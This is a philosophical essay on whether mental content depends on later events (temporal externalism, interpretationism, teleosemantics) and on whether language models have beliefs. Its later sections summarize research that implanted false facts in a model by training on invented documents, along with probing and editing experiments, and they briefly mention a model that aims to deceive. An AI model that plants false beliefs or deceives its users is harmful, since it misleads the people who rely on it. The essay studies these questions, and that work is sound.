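Temporal externalists would do better to explain Edwin's action by what his belief has in common in every continuation. In all of them, he believes that there is something in the tree of the sort he usually eats, and this is enough to explain why he fires. The drawback of this reply is that the part of the content that depends on the future does not help explain what he did.

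Another worry is that Edwin wouldn't know what he was thinking. Jackman replies that we also lack full knowledge of our community's past use and of the chemistry of water, so other forms of externalism have the same problem and the same solutions. Tyler Burge's solution for those other forms seems to carry over. When Edwin thinks "I am thinking that aves are tasty", his report uses the same concept as the thought it reports. Whatever later settles the content of one settles the content of the other, so the report can't be wrong about that content. But however much he reflects, Edwin still can't tell which of the two contents his thought has.

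In 2000, Jessica Brown made a different objection to temporal externalism, which Jackman quotes at length in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (2005). People who half understand a word like "arthritis" will usually accept correction from a doctor, which supports the view that the doctor's use helps determine what they mean. But, Brown says, "we do not defer to future linguistic practice" in this way. Suppose linguists in 1820 had a well-supported theory predicting that "Grant's zebra" would later apply to several different-looking kinds. The naturalists of the day would have expected the name to change its meaning, rather than worrying that their remark about striped feet was false.

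Jackman's answer depends on why a word's use changes. "Zipper" was a brand name that came to mean any such fastener because the brand was so successful. No one discovered anything, and earlier speakers who applied it only to the brand weren't wrong. But people stopped calling whales fish because they learned that whales are more like mammals in important ways. If we could foresee that in three years biochemists will stop calling a certain substance a protein, we would probably suspect that it isn't one now. Jackman thinks temporal externalism applies only to changes people make for reasons like those in the whale case, whereas the linguists in Brown's example would be predicting changes like that of "zipper".

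This reply works well for whales and proteins but less well for zebras. The facts about zebras are the same in both histories, and only the order in which the naturalists discover them differs. So although the later naturalists know more, what they know doesn't favour the meaning they happened to choose. If we told a naturalist in 1820 all the facts about zebras but nothing about later use, she might reasonably say that she hadn't decided which animals her word covered. Jackman points out that a later use can be an improvement even if it isn't the only possible one. That gives her a reason to adopt the later use, but hardly a reason to think she already meant it.

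(Brown also argued that the view has implausible consequences for what biologists can know. Tom Stoneham rejects this argument in *Temporal Externalism* (2003).)

*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* raises another objection. After seeing the plane, Edwin revises his beliefs about aves but still thinks that his understanding of the word has stayed the same. The paper argues that this requires a second, more stable belief about "ave", which guides the revisions without his being aware of it. According to the paper, this "meta-belief" must already leave a place for things like planes, but it is absurd to suppose that Edwin has beliefs about events he knows nothing of. People can think of water, by contrast, as whatever is in the lakes and rivers around them, which already exist.

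However, people can plan for things that don't exist yet. Nora can leave her house to her eldest grandchild before she has any grandchildren, without having any beliefs about the particular child who will get it. Edwin could similarly intend to use "ave" for whatever he and his neighbours turn out to be talking about. He may not even need that intention. A tendency to revise his beliefs in one way or another, followed by a sincere judgment that he has always meant the same thing, would produce the behaviour in the example, though in that case the judgment might be mistaken.

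### Dispositions or norms

Jussi Haukioja develops the idea about tendencies in *Semantic burden-shifting and temporal externalism* (2020). On this version, temporal externalism is true of a speaker's word if she is disposed to re-evaluate her use of it in response to information about how her community will use it later, even if she never receives that information. He argues that people probably have such dispositions for some words for natural kinds, such as animals and substances, and for some proper names.

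Reinikainen (2022), in *Meaning in time*, objects that we couldn't tell whether we had found such a disposition or created it. If a time traveller told John Locke how chemists would one day use the word "gold", and Locke changed his mind, the visit itself might have created the disposition. This makes the view hard to test, but it doesn't show that there was no fact about what Locke was disposed to do before the visit. Haukioja's version also has the advantage of basing temporal externalism on present facts about the speaker. Whether a word's meaning is open to later influence depends on the speaker's current dispositions, and only the outcome depends on the future, so the view could be true of some people's words and false of others'.

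Tanesini (2014), in *Temporal externalism*, thinks that a word's meaning depends on norms for using it correctly, and that people can establish these norms later and still apply them to what others said before. She rejects the view that the whole pattern of past, present and future use determines the meaning. Similarly, suppose a town bans vehicles from its park before anyone has invented the electric wheelchair. When a court later decides whether the ban covers electric wheelchairs, it presents its decision as an interpretation of the original ban, not as a new law.

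Reinikainen asks what would count as such an attempt failing. If the earlier speakers would have accepted the later norm, they were already committed to it, so nobody has established anything new. If they would have rejected it, the later speakers seem to have started a different practice. This objection is strong when one of these answers holds, but Edwin would have accepted either norm, depending on how he first came across it, so a later decision could still matter. Reinikainen's other objection is harder to answer. Later speakers may understand a past remark better than the person who made it, but it doesn't follow that they helped determine what it meant. A court can bind people to its reading of an old law because we have given courts that power, but nobody has given later islanders similar power over Edwin's thoughts.

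### A whole life or a whole policy

Interpretationists could reach a similar conclusion without giving later speakers any authority. Jackman suggests that the principle of charity should apply to past, present and future use together. For example, suppose that before any planes arrive, Edwin accepts 1,000 sentences containing "ave". Of these, 990 are true whether the word means *bird* or *flying thing*, five are true only if it means *bird*, and five only if it means *flying thing*. Each interpretation makes 995 of them true. Then he sees a plane in the sky, and over the rest of his life he accepts 40 more sentences that are true only if "ave" means *flying thing*. That interpretation makes 1,035 of his sentences true, and the other makes 995 true. An interpreter who considers his whole life should therefore say that he meant *flying thing* from the start, and that five of his early beliefs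 were false.

This method still allows for mistakes at any time, including the end of his life, because the best overall interpretation may make some of his last beliefs false. But simply adding up truths would give later use too much weight. "Meat" once meant food in general, and although English speakers have probably said far more by now using the narrower sense, we shouldn't conclude that medieval cooks were wrong to call bread meat. To avoid that conclusion, the interpreter needs Jackman's restriction to meanings that were accessible at the time.

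Even a whole life may not settle everything, since there will always be possible cases that nobody has considered. Gary Ebbs therefore argues that if meanings are completely determinate, use can never fix them, however far into the future we look. Jackman replies that our commitment to determinate meanings is more like a promise than a prediction. We undertake to decide new cases when they come up and to treat each decision as applying to what we said before. This makes sense of how people carry on a shared inquiry, but it leaves open what someone believes about a case that never comes up.

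Derek Ball also thinks that inquiry can help to fix a meaning without changing it, and defends temporal externalism at length in *Definition and dispute* (2024). In a handout, Ball compares the view with a saying attributed to Solon, that being happy requires "a complete life", because so much can change before the end. Happiness in this sense is a verdict on how a life has gone, so it is natural that we have to wait for it, but beliefs and desires are supposed to affect what people do during their lives.

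Interpretationists also have an alternative to waiting. Suppose that before Edwin has seen a plane, an interpreter knows his whole policy, including what he would say if he first saw one in the air or on the ground. When the plane arrives, she learns which of the two situations he is in, but nothing new about his dispositions. So if she couldn't choose between *bird* and *flying thing* before, his later use can decide between them only if she gives extra weight to the part of his policy that he happens to carry out.

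The same point applies to desires. At twenty, Hana says she wants a quiet life, but she has never asked herself whether she minds noise or company. If she were first offered a cottage beside a quarry, with no neighbours, she would take it and later say she had always wanted to be alone. If she were first offered a room in a crowded but silent monastery guesthouse, she would take that and later say she had always hated noise. Because she would take whichever came first, her desire at twenty is less specific than a desire for solitude, even if she gets the cottage and we might later conclude that solitude was what she wanted. But if she would have turned down the guesthouse whichever offer came first, her choice of the cottage reveals a preference she already had.

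### Which verdict suits which account

There are four possible views of a state whose content seems to depend on later events. It may have no content yet, its content may be indeterminate, later events may fix its content retroactively, or it may have content only relative to a particular course of later events. We can compare these views by applying each to two things Edwin might have said before he saw a plane.

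| Verdict | "Some aves are tasty" | "All aves lay eggs" |
|---|---|---|
| No content yet | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Indeterminate between *bird* and *flying thing* | True | Neither true nor false |
| Fixed retroactively, after he first sees a plane in the air | True | False |
| Relative to a continuation | True in both | True in one, false in the other |

The second row follows Hartry Field's proposal that a word can partially refer to each of two things, and that a sentence is true if it is true on both interpretations. The last two verdicts coincide if only one continuation is possible. If the future is open, Jackman's view combines the two verdicts. While Edwin is speaking, his words have a meaning only relative to a continuation, but later speakers can say what he meant without that qualification.

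The first verdict is clearly wrong about Edwin, who has been talking successfully about the creatures on his island for years. But on a theory of selected functions, it is right about S1's first firing and Swampman's first moments, since a later success can't explain why something was there earlier. Robert Williams should agree about Swampman, because his kind of interpretation has no evidence to start from until perceptual states have functions.

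A theory of selected functions should choose the second verdict on Edwin's early use of "ave". The word was useful because it helped the islanders deal with things that were both birds and flying things, and nothing in its history favours "bird" over "flying thing" as its meaning. If seeing planes later leads them to keep one way of using the word and drop the other, the surviving use may have a more definite function from then on. What Edwin said before remains indeterminate, though as Millikan would expect, the indeterminacy doesn't spread to his other words.

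Success semantics defines the contents of states by what would make actions succeed, so states can have contents straight away if the desires they serve have contents. Jamie Whyte thought that a basic desire is for whatever makes it go away and makes the person more likely to act the same way next time. If this means what *does* happen next time, Hana's first desire for chocolate gets its content only later. If it means what *would* happen, how she is disposed to learn fixes its content at once. The second reading is better because her desire has to explain why she goes to the fridge now.

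Pure interpretationists should choose the second verdict for Edwin too. They already have his whole policy, and it supports both interpretations equally, whatever happens to him tomorrow. They don't need to wait before attributing beliefs and desires to Swampman, because he has a rational policy as soon as he exists. An interpretationist who wants to make sense of whole lives can choose the fourth verdict instead, as long as she explains Edwin's actions by what his belief has in common across all the ways his life could continue.

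Retroactive content therefore remains an option only for temporal externalists, and even they have good reason to limit it to thoughts that people have by means of shared words. Brown points out that a conclusion about what words mean doesn't automatically apply to what people think, and Jackman accepts that extending it to thought needs a separate argument. Hana's belief that there is water in her glass may not depend on anyone's later decisions about how to use a word, and S1's first firing certainly doesn't.

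## What the criteria say about language models

Philosophers can now try these theories on an actual system, the large language model. A language model is a network of artificial neurons that receives text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In pre-training, developers run it on a huge collection of text and adjust it slightly after each prediction to make the actual next token more probable. They then usually fine-tune it, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A model's developers can find out how it was trained, whereas Swampman has no history and much of Hana's is unknown. They can also inspect every number inside the model and test it on as many inputs as they like.

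### Sentences in a file

The case for belief is easier to make for language agents than for a bare model. Language agents are programs that use a language model for reasoning but keep their memories and plans as text. The main example in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory and adds sentences about what it observes to a "memory stream". It uses the model to pick out important memories, draw general conclusions and plan the next day. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like.

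Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes that p if its memory stream contains a sentence with the content p, and desires that p if the stream contains "You desire that p". They check this proposal against the main theories of belief and desire.

| Theory | What it requires | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Inner states that have content, cause behaviour and mostly obey common-sense psychology | Yes |
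| Narrow dispositionalism | The right tendencies to act and to form other mental states | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as rational | Yes |
| Common-sense functionalism | States that play the roles common sense gives to belief and desire | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The right tendencies, including tendencies to have conscious experiences | Borderline at best, unless they are conscious |
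| Hedonic theory of desire | A tendency to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be so | No desires, unless they are conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | States that play the roles found by the science of human cognition | Perhaps not |

An earlier draft of the paper includes the point that a psychofunctionalist may deny that language agents have beliefs, because they are built very differently from people. The usual objection is that this is chauvinism, as Block said of refusing to credit Martians with thought. A supplemented interpretationist, who lets the interpreter consider more than behaviour, could also deny that the agents have beliefs, without requiring them to resemble us.

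The argument from representationalism is less secure than it looks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that English sentences have content and that the ones in the memory stream affect what the agent does. But a sentence in a closed diary has content too, because of how English speakers use it. Whether the agent has a belief with that content depends on how the model uses the sentence. Suppose the memory stream contained "The party is on Tuesday", but the agent told all its guests to come on Wednesday and bought food for Wednesday. It would be odd to say that it believed the party was on Tuesday.

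Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose language agents partly because language models on their own have less regular dispositions and less obvious inner representations. They accept that existing theories, which philosophers developed with people in mind, may have left out a condition, but they think anyone who proposes one must give good reasons for it. They conclude that a wide range of theories imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires.

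### Reading beliefs off a network

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants to find attitudes in the network itself. His project resembles Lewis's problem about Karl, except that the interpreter starts from the facts about a computation and its surroundings. His eventual aim is "thought logging", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. When a system plays chess, the log might record the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

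Knowing which concepts are active in a system would not be enough to show what it believes or wants. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active whether the system represented an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the whole proposition would not show whether the system believes it or wants it to be true, since expecting a war is different from wanting one.

Chalmers distinguishes upstream theories, which base content on information, from downstream theories, which base it on use. Methods for studying networks differ in the same way. Probing, which gives upstream evidence, means training a separate classifier to tell from a network's activity whether something is the case. Kenneth Li and colleagues probed a network trained on the board game Othello and could tell from its activity whether a given square held a black piece. They got downstream evidence by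 changing the activity to the pattern for a white piece, after which the network made moves that suited a white piece. Chalmers thinks the two kinds of evidence together make a stronger case than a probe alone.

Causal tracing relies almost entirely on downstream evidence. Researchers disrupt a model's processing of "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restore parts of the original activity to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris". They can then edit those parts to make the model place the tower in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. But the edited model may not mention the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called", so if the edit produces a belief, that belief is fragile.

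Neither method obviously extends to goals. Chalmers also avoids some of the dispute about minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand AI systems, but it leaves the status question open.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are more demanding. They give four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

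- **Accuracy:** what we decode from the state should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change them.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should use the state in the way one uses a belief to produce its output.

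Herrmann and Levinstein equate accuracy with carrying information, so accuracy is the upstream standard and use is the downstream one. Coherence concerns how the states relate to one another, and uniformity concerns how the vehicles encode their contents. Uniformity is partly for our own convenience, because a model could track the truth in a different way for each subject, but we would find it hard to read.

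Earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein shows why accuracy isn't enough. Other researchers had trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, but none of their test sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. This is a version of the disjunction problem, because on any set of sentences whose truth we can check, being true will nearly coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Requiring coherence doesn't exclude these properties either, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent.

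We can test for use by interfering with the state. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper. If we shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. But we can interpret this result only if we know what the model is trying to do, because a model that aims to deceive us also does better with true beliefs but gives different answers.

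### Cakes at 450 degrees

A model with a false belief is a useful test of these standards because most of them were designed around true beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible claims about recent events, some were subtle technical errors, and some were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Their most successful method trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

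One implanted fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F. The researchers gave the models tasks that depended on the implanted fact but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles, and had another model argue against them over four turns. The implanted facts generally survived, except for some of the blatant falsehoods. When the researchers stated the fact in the prompt instead of implanting it, the model often used it in its work but gave it up under pressure.

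They then looked inside the model with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. It mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 facts that it already knew. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. As Slocum and colleagues point out, detecting a falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The probes may be responding to something odd about the invented documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages.

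An interpretationist should say that the model trained on the cake documents believes that cakes bake at 450°F, because that belief explains its recipes, code and arguments. The model trained on the gravity documents is harder to interpret, because it used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There may be no definite answer about what it believes, as with people who half believe something.

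By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, a false belief about cakes needn't count against the model, because the accuracy standard applies to how the model represents truth across many subjects. The general probe's success is some evidence of uniformity. The oven code shows that the training affected the model's behaviour, but to establish use, we would have to show that the state the probe detects produces the code.

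A purely upstream account has more trouble because invented documents helped produce the model's state and hot ovens did not. The account might therefore imply that the state is about what documents say. A downstream account better explains why the state is about cakes, because the code will produce good cakes only if 450°F is the right temperature. This explanation assumes that the model is trying to produce good cakes.

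### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the idea behind interpretationism on nine models without looking inside them. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, a model decided whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf and decided whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result.

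For each case, the researchers gave the model 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating on a scale, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. If the model has a degree of belief z about the case, that one number should explain all 16 answers. For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) is log(x / (1 − x)), and α and β are fixed for each kind of decision. This means that a higher z can only make "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction the test would be trivial, because a single real number can encode any pattern of answers.

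A value of z worked out from some of a model's answers was used to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. For the best models, the stated probability alone was more than 90 per cent as useful as all their other answers together.

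Some of the prompts posed the same decision problem in different words. If z is the probability that the patient is ill, a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when 2z > 1 − z, or z > 1/3. The same threshold applies if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a false alarm. The strongest model mostly treated such prompts alike. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability.

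These results are good evidence that one can usefully attribute degrees of belief to capable models, at least for decisions like these. They show less about desire, because the prompts supplied the payoffs. As in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the interpreter does not have to infer the goals. She also takes the scale of z from the probabilities that the model states. This helps with the coin counter, which we could interpret as either 80 or 90 per cent confident, but only if we are justified in using stated probabilities to set the scale.

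It is also unclear whose beliefs these are, because some seem to belong to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general. In a further experiment on two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

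### What training selects for

Teleosemanticists need to know why training kept a model's current states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) traces the function of a particular set of connection strengths to its role in reducing the model's errors in training. On this account, training gives models selected functions without natural selection, as learning does for the rat. But this doesn't settle whether the states represent the world or only words.

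Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers a model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone had heard, people would go on writing "Warsaw". The model's answer would then be wrong if its task were to name the capital, but still right if its task were to predict the most likely next word.

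Pre-training seems to select for the likeliest word. For example, suppose that 70 per cent of the texts on some subject repeat a popular mistake and 30 per cent give the truth. If a model gives the mistake a probability p, its average error on the usual measure is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = 0.7. A model that always gave the truth a high probability would do worse.

Some sceptics argue that a model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and we track the truth because it helps us do that. A model might likewise predict text better if it could tell truths from popular mistakes, because truths are more common in textbooks and mistakes in gossip. A state of the model that helped in this way could have the function of tracking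 the truth even if the model's output often didn't track it.

This reply shows that pre-training could produce states about the world, but whether it did so in a given case depends on what explains the model's success. For Iwan Williams, a state that supposedly mirrors the world must affect the model's later processing, and the model must succeed because of the match. An experiment by other researchers gives some evidence of the first. They extracted the change in a model's activity that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same change when the model was about to write "China" could make it write "Beijing" instead, although for 37 per cent of countries it had no effect. The second requirement is harder to establish because the way people use the names of countries and cities also mirrors the geography, so the model may succeed by matching that usage instead.

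Fine-tuning may favour the the view that a language model's states represent the world rather than words. If raters prefer correct answers, the model is rewarded for answering "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital of Poland. But raters can also prefer an answer because it sounds right or because they share the model's mistake. Chalmers thinks that training rewards truth imperfectly, which seems fair, and how well it does so may vary by subject.

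Suppose a state first helped a model predict the word "Warsaw", and fine-tuning then kept it because it led to true answers. On a historical account, the state can then acquire a new function, as the vending machine did when its owners in Panama kept it for its new job, but what it represented during pre-training stays the same. However, fine-tuning may leave many states in place without selecting them. If fine-tuning only makes the model more polite, and the state for Warsaw survives because nothing competed with it, it is hard to see why the state's content should have changed. A pure interpretationist avoids this problem because she holds that a model's beliefs change whenever its policy changes in the right way.

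The order of training also matters for the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues took a model that had already been fine-tuned to answer questions and trained it to predict the invented documents. If we look only at this last stage, the new state about cakes has the function of predicting those documents. But the mechanisms that use the state already had the function of giving useful answers. On a consumer theory, the state should therefore represent whatever would have to be true for those answers to be useful, which is that cakes bake at 450°F. So the model has a false belief on this theory, even though the training that produced the belief worked perfectly.

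### The case against belief

The best-known argument against attributing thoughts about the world to language models concerns a prior question, whether they understand language at all. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never had any contact with a coconut, so Bender and Koller think that it can't understand the message, and that the same is true of a model trained only on text.

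This is a serious problem if content requires direct contact with things, but less so if indirect contact is enough. In Papineau's example, a thought is supposed to be about Lima even though the thinker has never seen the city, and most people learn about Lima from words. But they have seen other cities, while a model trained only on text has seen nothing. The argument also applies less well to systems that receive images or control robots.

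Some philosophers think that belief requires consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if aliens visited us, we could know that they had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. This seems to be how we would use the word "belief", but it doesn't show that something could have beliefs without being conscious.

A different worry is that models learn from text written by people who have beliefs. People who think a patient is probably ill also tend to recommend tests and accept bets on it, so a model that imitated their writing would give coherent answers whether or not it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. After all, Blockhead could pass their test. The experiments that change a network's internal activity partly answer this worry, because a table has no single state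 that would affect many different answers if it were changed. But these experiments cover only a few subjects, and Smolin and Wilder did not look for z inside their models.

Perhaps the strongest reason to doubt that language models have beliefs is that they lack clear desires. On most of the accounts considered so far, a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to guide action. A model that has only been pre-trained does nothing but give probabilities for the next token. Its states may be more like the activation of the rat's synapse, which represents food and makes the rat eat, than like Hana's belief about the water, which she can use for many purposes.

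Fine-tuned models are different in this respect. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the same estimate of a patient's risk apparently combined with many different payoffs to produce suitable decisions. This meets much of Millikan's requirement that beliefs and goals combine by inference. Even if the goals belong to whoever wrote the prompt, the model could still have beliefs. An accountant can work out how a client should reduce his taxes without caring how much he pays, and nobody doubts that she has beliefs about tax. She does, however, have other desires, such as to do her job well. Someone who thinks models have beliefs could say that they similarly want to follow instructions, but would need evidence that this is a desire and not just a description of what training has made them do.
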